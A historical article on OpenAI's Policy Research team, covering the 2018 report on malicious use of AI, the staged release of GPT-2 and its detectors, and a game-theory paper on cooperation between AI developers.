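# OpenAI's Policy Research Team, 2016 to 2024

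## The team's origins and the 2018 report on malicious use of AI

The Policy team at OpenAI, an artificial intelligence (AI) developer in San Francisco, studied how people might misuse AI, how a developer should release a powerful model, and how competing developers could cooperate on safety. Jack Clark led the team first. Miles Brundage later led its research side, which was called Policy Research and then AGI Readiness, and lasted until 2024. Other members included Amanda Askell, Gillian Hadfield and Gretchen Krueger.

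OpenAI was a young non-profit laboratory when the team took shape. Clark (2018), in *Written Testimony of Jack Clark*, told Congress that its goal was to ensure that powerful AI benefits all of humanity, partly through technical work and partly through analysis of AI's effects. Clark had come from journalism in 2016. He had covered neural networks for Bloomberg, according to CSET, a Georgetown University research centre where he later held a fellowship. In April 2018 he was Strategy and Communications Director. Brundage and Askell joined that year as research scientists working on policy. Brundage came from Oxford, and Askell had recently finished a doctorate in philosophy. Hadfield, a professor of law and economics, became a senior policy adviser in 2018 and kept her university post. By February 2019 Clark was Policy Director, and in a podcast interview, 80,000 Hours' *Askell, Brundage &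 Clark on whether policy has a hope*, he said that Askell and Brundage produced most of the ideas, while he spent perhaps half his time translating technical trends for policymakers.

In April 2018 OpenAI published its Charter, a short statement of principles. The Charter defined artificial general intelligence (AGI), the technology OpenAI hoped to build, as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". OpenAI was publishing most of its research at the time, but it expected safety and security concerns to reduce that in future and to make it more important to share work on safety, policy and standards.

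The Charter also contained an unusual pledge to stop competing with, and start assisting, any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to AGI before OpenAI did. OpenAI feared that the last stage of AGI development would become a race with no time for precautions. A typical trigger for the pledge would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. OpenAI left the specifics to case-by-case agreements and appointed nobody outside the company to judge whether a rival was close enough or careful enough. OpenAI's April 2026 principles no longer contain the pledge, as Euronews (2026) reported.

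Much of the team's early external work consisted of measuring AI and explaining it to officials. Clark and a colleague, Michael Page, helped with OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018), which estimated the computation used to train well-known AI systems. The researchers counted the arithmetic operations in each training run or, where a paper gave too little detail, estimated them from the number of chips and the training time. They found that the computation in the largest runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012. It had grown more than 300,000-fold, compared with the sevenfold growth that doubling every two years would have produced. Growth has since slowed. Epoch AI (2026), a research group that tracks such trends, estimates that the computation used to train leading language models has doubled every 5.2 months since 2020. Clark also helped to produce the AI Index, Stanford University's yearly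 collection of data on the field, and took part in expert work on AI at the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. In testimony to a House subcommittee on 18 April 2018, he asked the government to measure AI progress itself and suggested the standards agency NIST for the job. Askell and Geoffrey Irving, a safety researcher at OpenAI, argued in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019) that training AI on human judgments is limited by how well people reason, which researchers can test in experiments involving only people.

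### Who wrote the malicious use report

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, by Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2018), is the publication readers most often connect with the team's early years. Many people mistake it for an OpenAI product. Clark's testimony helps explain why, since he introduced the report by saying "At OpenAI, we have been thinking about these issues" before he mentioned "a wide set of stakeholders". Brundage also later worked at OpenAI, which adds to the confusion.

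When the report came out in February 2018, Brundage worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Only three of the 26 authors listed OpenAI as their affiliation: Clark, Page and Dario Amodei. Eight listed Oxford and four listed Cambridge. The names appear in order of contribution, with Clark third, Page twenty-third and Amodei last. The University of Cambridge's launch announcement, *Global AI experts sound the alarm*, lists OpenAI among the contributing organizations, alongside the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, and the Center for a New American Security, a think tank.

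Work on the report began at a workshop in Oxford on 19 and 20 February 2017, called "Bad Actor Risks in Artificial Intelligence". Brundage chaired it with Shahar Avin of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. AI researchers and specialists in cybersecurity, drones, autonomous weapons and counterterrorism thought up attacks and then defences. On the second day a smaller group voted on which defences seemed useful and tractable. Brundage, Avin and others drafted the text from the notes and further research, then circulated it for comment. Clark and Amodei attended from OpenAI. Askell and Page, then at the Centre for Effective Altruism, a charity, also attended. OpenAI drew several of its policy researchers from this circle, but the report is poor evidence of what the team could produce by itself.

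### From properties of AI to predictions about attacks

Brundage and colleagues considered only deliberate harm. They defined malicious use loosely, as any practice intended to compromise the security of individuals, groups or a society. They limited the report to technology that already existed, at least as a research demonstration, or that was plausible within five years. They excluded accidents and mass unemployment. They also excluded the danger that rival developers would cut corners on safety to get ahead, which Askell, Brundage and Hadfield addressed in a 2019 paper.

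The report's argument starts from several properties of AI. The technology is dual-use, meaning that people can use the same system or knowledge for good or harm. A program that searches software for flaws helps both the owner who wants to fix them and the intruder who wants to exploit them. A drone that delivers parcels differs little from one that delivers explosives. AI systems are also cheap to run and copy once trained, and new methods spread quickly, often within weeks, because researchers publish them. Some systems outperform any human at their task. AI also lets an attacker stay anonymous and at a distance from the victim. Finally, AI systems have weaknesses of their own. For example, a classifier can misread an image after a few pixels are altered, even though a person still reads it correctly.

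"The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence" argued that existing threats would expand because AI systems are cheap, easy to copy and quick to spread. Its main example was spear phishing, in which an attacker tailors a message to one victim. This works better than mass phishing, but the attacker has to choose the victim, study their contacts and write something plausible, and so must trade scale against effectiveness. If software does the research and the writing, the trade-off weakens. More people can then mount such attacks, each can mount more of them, and victims who were never worth the labour become worth attacking. The report cited a system built by researchers at the security firm ZeroFox, which wrote tailored tweets and got a high rate of clicks on a link.

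They also expected new threats. Some attacks would use abilities that people lack, such as convincingly imitating a stranger's voice or controlling a large swarm of drones. Others would exploit the defenders' own AI, for example by altering a road sign so that a self-driving car misreads it. Finally, they expected the typical attack to become more effective, more finely targeted, harder to trace and more likely to exploit flaws in AI systems.

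The authors applied this reasoning to three domains of security and wrote short fictional scenarios for each:

- In digital security, an AI system works out from an administrator's online profile which advertisement she will click on. The brochure she opens carries malware that steals her password.
- In physical security, a commercial cleaning robot joins the others in a government building, recognises a minister and sets off a hidden bomb.
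- In political security, police stop a man planning a protest because a prediction system has flagged his angry posts and his purchases.

The authors presented these as illustrations of a range, and warned that some might prove technically impossible within five years.

The report's four recommendations were modest by comparison. The first two were that policymakers should work closely with technical researchers, and that researchers should take the dual-use nature of their work seriously, by letting it influence what they study and by warning those whom a foreseeable misuse would affect. The other two were that the field should adopt good practices from areas with longer experience of such problems, above all computer security, and that it should bring more kinds of people into the discussion. The recommendations reflected a worry from the workshop that two tendencies would make each other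 worse: officials who did not understand AI might write bad rules, and researchers might avoid the subject for fear of damaging their field's reputation or funding.

The clearest practice to import was red teaming, in which experts deliberately attack their own organisation's systems to find weaknesses before an enemy does. The report recommended that AI developers use it extensively. It also left questions open, including whether there were too many possible attacks for any exercise to cover, and how red teams could share what they learned without teaching it to attackers.

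### Openness and its limits

The report's discussion of publication mattered most for OpenAI's later history. In 2018, machine-learning researchers put most new work online, often with the code. Brundage and colleagues saw clear benefits in this because it let researchers build on one another's results, but it also gave attackers new tools. They asked whether researchers should sometimes delay or withhold a result and suggested several mechanisms to study, but did not propose a rule.

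One was risk assessment before publication, in which researchers would ask what could happen if a capability became widely available and use the answer to decide how much to release. The report treated openness as a matter of degree. A developer can publish a rough description, an outline of the algorithm, or the full code with a trained model and a tutorial. The less it shares, the more skill and computing power others need to reproduce the result, which slows both attackers and honest researchers. The report gave voice imitation as an example of a capability that might be too risky to publish in full, but added that openness could help security researchers test defences against it.

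Under central access licensing, customers would use a capability through the provider's computers without receiving the underlying system. The provider could limit the speed of use, forbid harmful uses in its terms and take offenders to court. OpenAI later sold access to its own models in this way. The authors recognized several weaknesses. A patient user might reconstruct a model from its answers. Outsiders might build an equivalent, which would make the restriction largely ineffective. Well-meaning researchers would also lose access to the system's inner workings.

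The remaining option was selective sharing, in which a developer would pass hazardous work, such as tools for automated hacking, only to organisations that met agreed standards of security and conduct, and perhaps accepted inspections. Companies already exchanged information about cyberattacks through similar groups. If the organisations found no harm in wider release, the developer would publish the work.

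Brundage and colleagues warned against using concerns about misuse as an excuse for more secrecy than the danger requires, "for instance, when the real motivation is about corporate competitiveness". They proposed that anyone who restricts publication should do so openly and state the reasons, so that others can evaluate them. This safeguard is sensible but partial, because a stated reason can be sound without being the real one, and an outsider who cannot examine the withheld model has little to check the reason against. Two months later, OpenAI announced in its Charter that it expected to publish less, and gave safety and security as its reasons.

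Several objections came from workshop participants and from the authors. Some participants thought the biggest threat from AI was the concentration of power in the organisations that control it. Central access would add to that concentration, and the authors had placed such systemic dangers outside their scope. One technical defence under discussion was to prove mathematically that an AI system behaves as intended, but other participants doubted that engineers could ever do this for complex systems. The authors thought controls on the spread of code were unlikely to succeed fully, because some developers would not comply and capable attackers could steal what they wanted. They pointed to export controls on cryptography as a precedent to avoid, or at least to follow very cautiously. The 26 authors also acknowledged that they still disagreed with one another on many points.

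### The forecasts against later evidence

The five-year window closed in February 2023. Any judgement of the forecasts has to allow for their loose framing. The authors attached no probabilities, and strictly speaking the window applied to the technology, not to how often criminals would use it. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a co-author, spoke of "the next five to ten years" in the Cambridge announcement, which would extend the period to 2028.

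The prediction that existing threats would expand has the best support. On 24 November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned that it had seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September, according to *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026), an article on the news site The Record. The agency said AI was making attackers faster and more persistent, widening their reach and cutting their costs. The 2018 report had described a similar mechanism for spear phishing. The evidence is incident reports from organisations in several sectors of one country, with no published count, so it supports the direction of the forecast better than its size.

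The report was less accurate about timing. The authors expected attacks using machine learning "soon, if they have not done so already", and cited a survey at a security conference in which 62 percent of respondents expected AI-assisted attacks within a year. Isolated cases may well have come that early, but a surge did not. In September 2026, Martin (2026) still wrote in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that software makers were issuing patches at record rates while nobody had observed a comparable rise in attacks. The rise that the NCSC then reported began more than three years after the forecast window closed. The underlying technology did arrive within the window, since anyone could use a language model to write fluent, tailored messages by early 2023.

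The prediction of new threats has much less support. According to the NCSC, "none of the weaknesses being exploited are new or novel", and the attackers' tools gave them no capability that a typical attacker would otherwise lack. Richard Horne, the agency's chief executive, had said three weeks earlier that AI had not created new ways to attack, but that people could now find and exploit long-tolerated flaws on a vast scale, as Martin (2026) reported in *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*. The agency used stronger language in December, when it published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (NCSC, 2026). The two positions are compatible, because a much more capable attacker can still enter through an old, unpatched flaw. These statements are about intrusions, so they do not settle the forecasts of voice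 impersonation or of attacks on AI systems themselves.

The expected change in the character of attacks is also only partly visible. Attacks have become more persistent, which fits the forecast that they would become more effective. But the NCSC was mainly concerned about organisations that neglect basic precautions, which suggests broad opportunism more than the fine targeting the report forecast.

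Brundage and colleagues had declined to give a firm answer on whether AI would favour attackers or defenders. In September 2026, Dave Chismon, a senior technical official at the NCSC, judged that it favoured attackers because defenders could not yet use it as freely. Horne's figures are a reason not to treat that judgement as final: AI was also helping to find and fix flaws faster than ever, and the project that maintains Linux, the widely used operating system, had patched more than a thousand in a month.

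The authors expected forged images and recordings in politics to become hard to tell from real ones, though in 2018 they thought authentication was still ahead of forgery. They were right about images. Luke Emberson and Amreeta Das, in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, found that US adults recognise pictures from early versions of the image generator Midjourney about 71 percent of the time, but pictures from models released since 2025 only 54 percent of the time, where guessing would give 50 percent. The test did not measure whether such pictures change votes or beliefs.

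The forecasts about physical attacks have been the least accurate. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* warned that cheap autonomous robots would let small groups and individuals do what only armies could do before. The nearest well-known case is the killing of the Iranian nuclear scientist Mohsen Fakhrizadeh in November 2020 with a computer-assisted machine gun. According to press accounts, a state intelligence service carried out the killing, with a human operator firing the gun remotely.

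The NCSC's findings of November 2026 also bear on the report's proposals. Many attackers were using software that security professionals had built for red teaming, so the practice that Brundage and colleagues most wanted to import has itself proved dual-use. The agency attributed the low cost of the attacks largely to the wide availability of this software, combined with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers", who sell access to a developer's hosted models without permission. Brundage and colleagues had asked whether the gap between those with central access and those without it would be wide enough for licensing to work. It was not wide enough for the attacks that the NCSC described, because attackers could run their own open model or buy access to a restricted one.

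## The staged release of GPT-2 in 2019

In February 2019 OpenAI announced a language model called GPT-2 but withheld the full version because people might misuse it. OpenAI was acting on its Charter, in which it had said it expected to publish less. A language model is a program that learns from a large body of text to predict the next word, and it writes by predicting one word after another. The largest version of GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters, or weights, which are the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone who has the weights can run or alter the model without the developer's help, so a developer cannot take back a release.

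### What GPT-2 could do and why OpenAI withheld it

OpenAI trained GPT-2 on eight million web pages that Reddit users had linked to in posts other users approved of. Given a sentence or two, the model could continue in the same style for a page or more. *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI's announcement, described the model's limits fairly frankly. On familiar subjects such as Brexit, about half of GPT-2's attempts were reasonable, but it did worse on technical subjects and sometimes wrote about fires burning under water. It also set records on several language tests without being trained specifically for them. On one test of working out what a pronoun refers to, it scored 70.7%, against a previous record of 63.7% and a human score above 92%.

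Clark (2024) recalled in *Import AI 375* that the researchers had seen abilities improve steadily as they enlarged the model, so they were thinking not only about GPT-2 but also about the successors someone could build by enlarging it further.

OpenAI named four possible misuses of GPT-2: misleading news articles, impersonation, abusive or fake posts on social media, and automated spam and phishing. It also showed that developers could fine-tune the model (train it further on a narrower set of texts) to write product reviews with a chosen star rating. It released only a small version, with a technical paper, and withheld the training data, the training code and the larger models' weights.

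OpenAI knew that some other groups could reproduce the work, but it expected its decision to limit how many did so at first and to give the field time to discuss the consequences. It called the decision an experiment and said it was not sure the decision was right. Brundage told 80,000 Hours that laboratories had held back results before, but that OpenAI was publicly saying it was doing so because of possible misuse. The 2018 report on malicious use had called for that kind of openness about restrictions.

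### The schedule

In February, OpenAI promised only to discuss its strategy again in six months. It announced the staged release in a May update, which described a plan to publish successively larger versions with time between them to study the effects.

| 2019 | Largest public version | Published with it |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million parameters | Technical paper and code for generating text |
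| May | 355 million | Dataset of outputs from all four sizes, and a first analysis of how to detect them |
| August | 774 million | Report on the release so far, and a model legal agreement for sharing models |
| November | 1.5 billion | A detector for the model's text |

(OpenAI's earlier posts gave the three smaller sizes as 117, 345 and 762 million.)

In May, OpenAI justified the second step partly by saying that many others could already train a model of that size. It also considered how easily different users could get coherent text from each version, how much human help this took, what misuse it had seen, and the demand for good uses. It did not publish a formula for weighing these factors, or a threshold that would have stopped the next release.

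### What OpenAI did between releases

Irene Solaiman, Brundage, Clark and others described the work in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), which OpenAI published in August and revised in November. They divided potential malicious actors into three tiers. The lowest tier consisted of people with little skill or money, who might be motivated by ideology or curiosity. The middle tier consisted of people with moderate programming skill who could build a malicious product, such as a spam tool. The top tier consisted of skilled, well-funded groups with long-term aims, including state-sponsored groups.

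The team watched public online forums for signs that anyone in the lower two tiers was misusing GPT-2. By November, OpenAI had seen some talk of using it for spam and phishing, but no malicious code, instructions or actual cases. It summed this up as "no strong evidence of misuse so far".

This finding is limited because skilled and state-backed groups do not usually discuss their plans on public forums, so the method could not detect the people best able to exploit the model, as Solaiman and colleagues acknowledged. The full model was also not public during the nine months of monitoring, so the lack of visible misuse of the smaller versions was only indirect evidence about what people would do with the largest one.

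OpenAI also gave four research organisations access to the larger versions before their release, under non-commercial legal agreements. Cornell University studied whether people believed the model's text. The University of Texas at Austin studied whether software could still detect the text after fine-tuning. The University of Oregon developed tests for bias. The Middlebury Institute's centre on terrorism and extremism fine-tuned GPT-2 on white supremacist, Marxist, jihadist and anarchist writing, and OpenAI reported that the resulting models could produce propaganda for each ideology. This was the clearest demonstration that someone could adapt the model for harm, but it did not show that the propaganda would recruit anyone or that extremists lacked propaganda already.

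OpenAI's own staff tested GPT-2 for biases about gender, race and religion. They published the results in a model card, a short document that describes a model's limits for users. OpenAI called the tests qualitative and incomplete, and said the field needed common standards for them.

### Whether people believed the text

Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain ran the Cornell study, which asked people whether fake news articles written by GPT-2 were credible. Participants rated articles from the 355-million-parameter version credible about 66% of the time. For the two larger versions, the figure was about 75%, close to the result for real New York Times articles. In an earlier account of the same research, OpenAI reported 72% for GPT-2 in one group of participants and 83% for the newspaper.

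A person had picked the fake articles from a larger number of outputs. OpenAI defended this as a simulation of real disinformation campaigns, in which a human operator would also choose the best attempts. That is reasonable, but the study therefore measured the combined work of GPT-2 and a human editor. It provides little evidence of what GPT-2 could do unsupervised, at the volume that had worried OpenAI in February. Readers may also find an article credible without changing their minds.

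The Cornell researchers also had people rate the three larger versions out of 10 for credibility. The 355-million version scored 6.07, the 774-million version 6.72 and the full model 6.91. OpenAI said that the small difference between the last two made it more inclined to release the full model. This reasoning is sound for the added risk of one release, since the 774-million version was already public. But a developer who always compares the next model with the last one it released can reach a dangerous model through a series of small steps that each look acceptable. In August, however, OpenAI had said that the research on credibility made it generally more cautious about releasing language models.

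### Whether software could detect it

If software could reliably recognise GPT-2's text, platforms could filter it and reduce the danger. OpenAI first tried simple classifiers, which classify a text by how often particular words and pairs of words occur in it. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. The classifiers were right 88% of the time on text from the smallest version of GPT-2, but only 74% of the time on text from the largest.

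For the November release, OpenAI built a better detector by training RoBERTa, an existing language model, to tell GPT-2's output from ordinary web pages. It detected about 95% of the full model's text. OpenAI judged this not accurate enough to use alone and thought platforms would also need human judgment and data about where a text came from.

The reason is the base rate, the share of synthetic text among everything the detector checks. Suppose that 1% of 10,000 texts are synthetic and that a detector misclassifies 5% of each kind. It flags 95 of the 100 synthetic texts and 495 of the 9,900 human texts, so only about 16% of its 590 flags are correct. In August OpenAI had estimated that a working system would need accuracy of 99.9% to 99.99%. At 99.9%, the detector would wrongly flag about ten human texts, and about 91% of its flags would be correct.

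These figures also may not hold when someone is trying to evade the detector. Accuracy fell when someone fine-tuned the model or changed its sampling method, and by publishing the detector, OpenAI let evaders test their methods against it.

Detection got harder as models improved, as OpenAI had predicted. In January 2023, two months after launching ChatGPT, OpenAI released a new detection tool, described in *New AI classifier for indicating AI-written text* (2023). On a test set of difficult English texts, the tool caught 26% of the AI-written texts and wrongly flagged 9% of the human-written ones. Applied to the 10,000 texts above, those rates would produce 26 correct flags and 891 false ones. Times Higher Education's *OpenAI shelves chatbot text detector over accuracy concerns* reported that academics worried students would be accused of cheating and have little means to rebut the charge.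 OpenAI withdrew the tool on 20 July 2023 because of its low accuracy.

### The charge of hype

Many academic researchers disliked the February announcement. *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (Howard, 2019), published a day later, summarized their complaints that the model was nothing special and that OpenAI had no reason to withhold it except to attract media attention. The press coverage made the reaction worse. OpenAI had briefed selected journalists under embargo, which The Next Web called fairly normal, and headlines about an AI too dangerous to release all appeared on the same day.

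Clark had sought this kind of coverage, though he presumably didn't want those headlines. He told 80,000 Hours that OpenAI was like a lawnmower maker that tried to get press by announcing that its mower leaked a little oil. He thought journalists wanted to write about the risks of AI, and that giving them a concrete case might lead to a better discussion. Askell defended the approach as honest, because people who disagreed with the decision could at least see how OpenAI had made it.

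The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), which had contributed to the 2018 report, complained more specifically that OpenAI had published a list of general risks without a rigorous risk assessment, and had let journalists use the full model before academics could. EFF also objected to the phrase "responsible disclosure", which OpenAI had borrowed from computer security, where it means that a researcher keeps a flaw secret until the software's maker has fixed it. Nobody could issue a fix for fake news, and in February OpenAI had set no date for full release. The May plan partly addressed the last point but still set no date for the final release.

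Nobody outside OpenAI can determine its motives. But EFF was right about the missing evidence, and Clark later conceded that the team had not run enough experiments to justify listing each misuse. For example, it had warned of online impersonation without testing it. He thought the study of fake news had been more useful because it gave people a fact to argue about.

### The harm to open research

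Anima Anandkumar, a Caltech professor and director of machine-learning research at the chipmaker Nvidia, accused OpenAI of using its influence to make research "more closed and inaccessible", in comments that The Lowdown Blog (2019) reproduced from The Verge. She told VentureBeat that the policy would hurt students and researchers who lacked the resources to train such a model themselves, and would do little to stop malicious groups from copying it. Askell and Brundage replied that they were not confident the good uses would outweigh the bad, and that OpenAI was considering access for vetted researchers. The four partnerships that followed addressed the objection only for the institutions OpenAI had selected.

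In *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model* (2019), an open letter in The Gradient, the Stanford researcher Hugh Zhang argued that secrecy was the wrong defence. He distinguished destructive technologies such as nuclear weapons from deceptive ones such as Photoshop. Knowing about nuclear weapons protects nobody from fallout, but people who know that photographs can be faked are harder to fool. He therefore wanted OpenAI to publicise GPT-2's abilities as widely as possible and, if it thought it had to delay the release, to commit to a date.

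The Gradient also published a reply, *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model*, which questioned whether Photoshop was a relevant comparison. Each doctored photograph takes human labour, whereas GPT-2, as Brundage pointed out to 80,000 Hours, could write at a superhuman rate and scale. Public scepticism does not help much against a flood of spam, and it is harmful if people stop believing true reports. Zhang's argument still counts against withholding the model for long, because the announcement alone could not teach most people what such models do.

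### Replication

The policy could delay access to such a model only until others built one. By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. That month two researchers at Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, released the weights of their own 1.5-billion-parameter version. *OpenGPT-2*, which they wrote with colleagues, argued that OpenAI's strategy depended on such models being difficult to replicate, and offered their model for others to build on.

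In MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019), Cohen also argued that large language models were the best tools for detecting their own text, so withholding them slowed defenders more than imitators. The evidence on this is mixed. OpenAI's detectors did improve when it trained them on text from larger models. But anyone could get that text, because OpenAI had published about 250,000 samples from each version in May. OpenAI's best detector was also built on RoBERTa, not GPT-2. Defenders who wanted to study fine-tuned versions had a greater need for the weights themselves.

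Connor Leahy, a student in Germany, also trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters and decided not to release it. In *Addendum* he admitted that his model was weaker than the original, so releasing it would matter less. He still expected a release to have some effect, and thought it would undermine his argument for caution.

OpenAI had to choose the length of each stage without knowing when a rival's release would make the delay pointless. Solaiman and colleagues admitted that they could not learn how far other laboratories had got in replicating GPT-2. OpenAI explained that such conversations meant talking candidly about proprietary systems, and that it was often unclear whom to ask.

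### The effect on publication norms

Several developers took up parts of the approach. The Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington held back the larger versions of GROVER, a model that could write and detect fake news. Hugging Face, a company that distributes AI models, declined to release a large conversational model based on GPT-2. AI21 Labs, a start-up, released only a 345-million-parameter version of its text generator, and pointed out that this matched what others had made public. Salesforce, by contrast, released the full version of CTRL, a model slightly larger than GPT-2, in September 2019, but included a discussion of the ethics and a code of conduct for users.

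OpenAI also worked with the Partnership on AI, an association of companies and research groups, on questions that researchers could ask themselves before publishing. This became a project on responsible publication norms. Peter Eckersley, the Partnership's research director, called the staged release "a useful experiment". Others quoted by MIT Technology Review were less impressed. Chip Huyen, an engineer at Nvidia, thought that it had achieved little for GPT-2, because the model was too easy to replicate, but that it might serve as a precedent. Oren Etzioni, who led the Allen Institute and had adopted the method himself, questioned "whether all the fanfare was warranted".

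By November other groups had released larger models than GPT-2, so withholding the full model did little to protect people. OpenAI finished its schedule anyway, to give the field one complete example of a staged release.

### Clark's and Brundage's later judgements

Clark was hard on himself when he looked back in June 2024, after leaving OpenAI. He wrote that every misuse on the team's list had happened, but mostly much later, with much better models, and so far with less serious effects than the team had expected. They had not listed the most disruptive use, which was people filling the internet with low-grade text to earn money. He thought they had gone wrong by imagining what "an evil OpenAI" would do. Few malicious groups had OpenAI's skills, and misuse spread only once products such as ChatGPT made the technology easy to use.

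He also suspected that caution had backfired, because other researchers wanted to prove OpenAI wrong and may have produced more replications than if it had simply published the model. Gokaslan and Cohen fit this description. GROVER, which Clark also listed, fits it less well, since its developers had copied OpenAI's caution. No one can check what would have happened otherwise, and large companies had their own reasons to build such models.

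Last, he argued that nobody can control a technology that becomes a hundred times cheaper in five years. Training GPT-2 had cost perhaps $50,000 in 2019 and, by his rough estimate, about $250 in 2024. The cost has kept falling. In January 2026 Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founding researchers, put the drop at 600-fold over seven years, in a passage quoted by Willison. This is a strong argument against any plan to keep a model scarce permanently, but a much weaker one against a nine-month delay, which was all that OpenAI attempted.

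OpenAI later wrote that it had treated GPT-2 with "outsized caution" because it had expected AGI to arrive in a sudden leap, and so had used the systems of the day for practice. In March 2025, Brundage replied that none of the caution had rested on that assumption, according to *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history* (Nolan, 2025). He said that OpenAI had released the model step by step and shared what it learned, which was the same gradual approach the company now recommended.

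The 2019 record mostly supports Brundage. On the day of the announcement, he told 80,000 Hours that evidence was growing for "a more sort of gradual world", and OpenAI's published reasons concerned misuse of text. OpenAI's account also has some support. Clark told MIT Technology Review in August 2019 that developers of AGI would need many historical examples of how to handle high-stakes research, and that OpenAI was creating one. Brundage's description also makes the release sound more planned than it was, since the stages came three months after the decision to withhold the full model.

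Brundage and Clark disagree more about the lessons than about the facts. Clark concluded that people who want to restrict a technology should bring strong evidence, because their forecasts of timing and severity are usually poor. Brundage feared that OpenAI was setting up a burden of proof under which it would keep releasing models unless someone had "overwhelming evidence of imminent dangers". He called that mentality very dangerous for advanced systems.

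In April 2026 Anthropic, a rival developer, restricted its model Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations, which were to use it to secure their software. Unlike OpenAI in 2019, Anthropic was responding to a hacking ability that its model already had, which Epoch AI confirmed in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). Anthropic also limited who could use the model, whereas OpenAI had published smaller versions of GPT-2 first.

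## Proposals for cooperation and checkable claims between AI developers

OpenAI had held back GPT-2 while other groups were building their own versions. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) took up the general problem of when a company can be careful if its competitors may not be.

### Why a race can weaken safety

Companies in most industries have financial reasons to make safe products. Customers prefer them, courts make companies pay for harm, and regulators punish violations. Askell and colleagues thought all of these were weaker in AI. Customers cannot judge the safety of a complex model, and even its developer may not know how it will fail. Many of the victims are not customers. For example, a court may buy a biased program for predicting crime, but the defendants suffer from its errors. Lawsuits work badly when the harm is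 diffuse, such as a general loss of trust in online sources, or so large that the company could never pay for it. Regulators often know too little about the technology, act slowly, and face companies that can move to another country.

Competition makes this worse if speed is valuable. A company that cuts its safety testing gets ahead, which gives the others a reason to cut theirs. The companies end up in roughly the same order as if they had all stayed careful, but with riskier systems. This is a collective action problem, in which all would gain if all cooperated but each expects to do better by not cooperating. Drug companies also want to reach the market quickly, and Askell and colleagues thought that regulation, liability and market pressure were the most plausible reason drug companies do not race to the bottom in the same way.

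The argument assumes at least a moderate advantage to being first. A pioneer can lock in customers and acquire scarce hardware, data and staff, but a latecomer can copy the pioneer's research and learn more about the market before investing. Some economists think latecomers often do better. Askell and colleagues accepted that the assumption might be false for AI, and described their work as an analysis of pessimistic scenarios, not a forecast. Their argument did not require the race to have a finish line, since companies can also compete indefinitely to stay ahead. They treated companies as caring only about profit, though they did not believe this, and warned that treating companies this way can lead them to behave this way.

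### The model

In the model, two developers each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Cooperating means keeping up an acceptable level of safety work, and the developers still compete on everything else. Each developer assigns a probability *p* to the other cooperating, and expects one of four payoffs:

- *a* if both cooperate
- *b* if it cooperates and the other defects
- *c* if it defects and the other cooperates
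- *d* if both defect

It is rational to cooperate when the expected payoff is higher than that of defecting:

*p·a* + (1 − *p*)·*b* > *p·c* + (1 − *p*)·*d*

This is the same as *p*(*a* − *c*) > (1 − *p*)(*d* − *b*). The left side is the expected gain from returning the other's cooperation instead of exploiting it, and the right side is the expected loss from being careful alone. The five factors that Askell and colleagues identified follow from changing one quantity at a time. OpenAI's *Why responsible AI development needs cooperation on safety* (2019), a summary for general readers, gave examples from AI and other industries.

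| Factor | Change | Illustration |
|---|---|---|
| High trust | *p* rises | A developer shows how much it invests in safety |
| Shared upside | *a* rises | Good safety norms prevent failures and misuse |
| Low exposure | *b* rises | Electronics makers that gave up lead solder lost little to those that did not, because the EU would not let the latter sell there |
| Low advantage | *c* falls | A maker of non-standard USB connectors finds that they fit few devices |
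| Shared downside | *d* falls | An accident damages public trust in the whole industry |

A footnote in the paper reverses the effects of *b* and *c*, but the directions given above follow from the inequality. As an exception, more trust makes a player less likely to cooperate in games where each player does best by doing the opposite of the other.

Suppose *a* = 10, *b* = −4, *c* = 8 and *d* = 2. The condition becomes 2*p* > 6(1 − *p*), so a developer should cooperate only if it thinks the other is more than 75% likely to do so. If a market rule stops a careless developer from taking a careful one's customers, and so raises *b* to 0, the threshold falls to 50%. A fine that cuts *c* to 4 has the same effect. But if *c* is 12, a developer gains more by exploiting a careful rival than by being careful too. Each developer then does better by defecting whatever the other does, even though both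 would prefer 10 each to 2 each.

Askell and colleagues presented the five factors side by side, but the arithmetic implies that some must come first. Building trust helps only if *a* is already larger than *c*. Otherwise someone has to change the payoffs first, for example through penalties, liability or a market that excludes unsafe products. Repeated dealings can partly change them too, because a company that exploits a rival can expect retaliation later. Askell and colleagues therefore thought their one-round game was, if anything, too pessimistic.

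### The four strategies

Askell and colleagues recommended four strategies. Developers and others should correct false beliefs about AI, including the belief that companies' interests conflict more than they do. Developers should work together on research that helps all of them, such as safety methods, datasets and defences against fake media. They should open more of their work to outside scrutiny, if possible in small reciprocal steps so that nobody risks much at once. Governments, funders and the industry should penalise low safety standards and reward high ones with incentives such as early access to the newest computing hardware.

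Researchers at rival companies now publish some work together. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), on why training makes some unwanted traits more common in models, has co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, a safety organisation. The paper presents its broader views on AI risk as Apollo's alone. Such work lets researchers learn what their rivals know, but it does little to change what a company gains by rushing a product.

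Evidence from other industries suggests that the fourth strategy needs government backing. After the Three Mile Island accident, the American nuclear industry created the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects plants and shares the results within the industry. Askell and colleagues noted that experts generally consider the institute more successful than Responsible Care, the chemical industry's voluntary programme. They suggested this may be because the institute has an agreement with a government regulator that can impose real sanctions.

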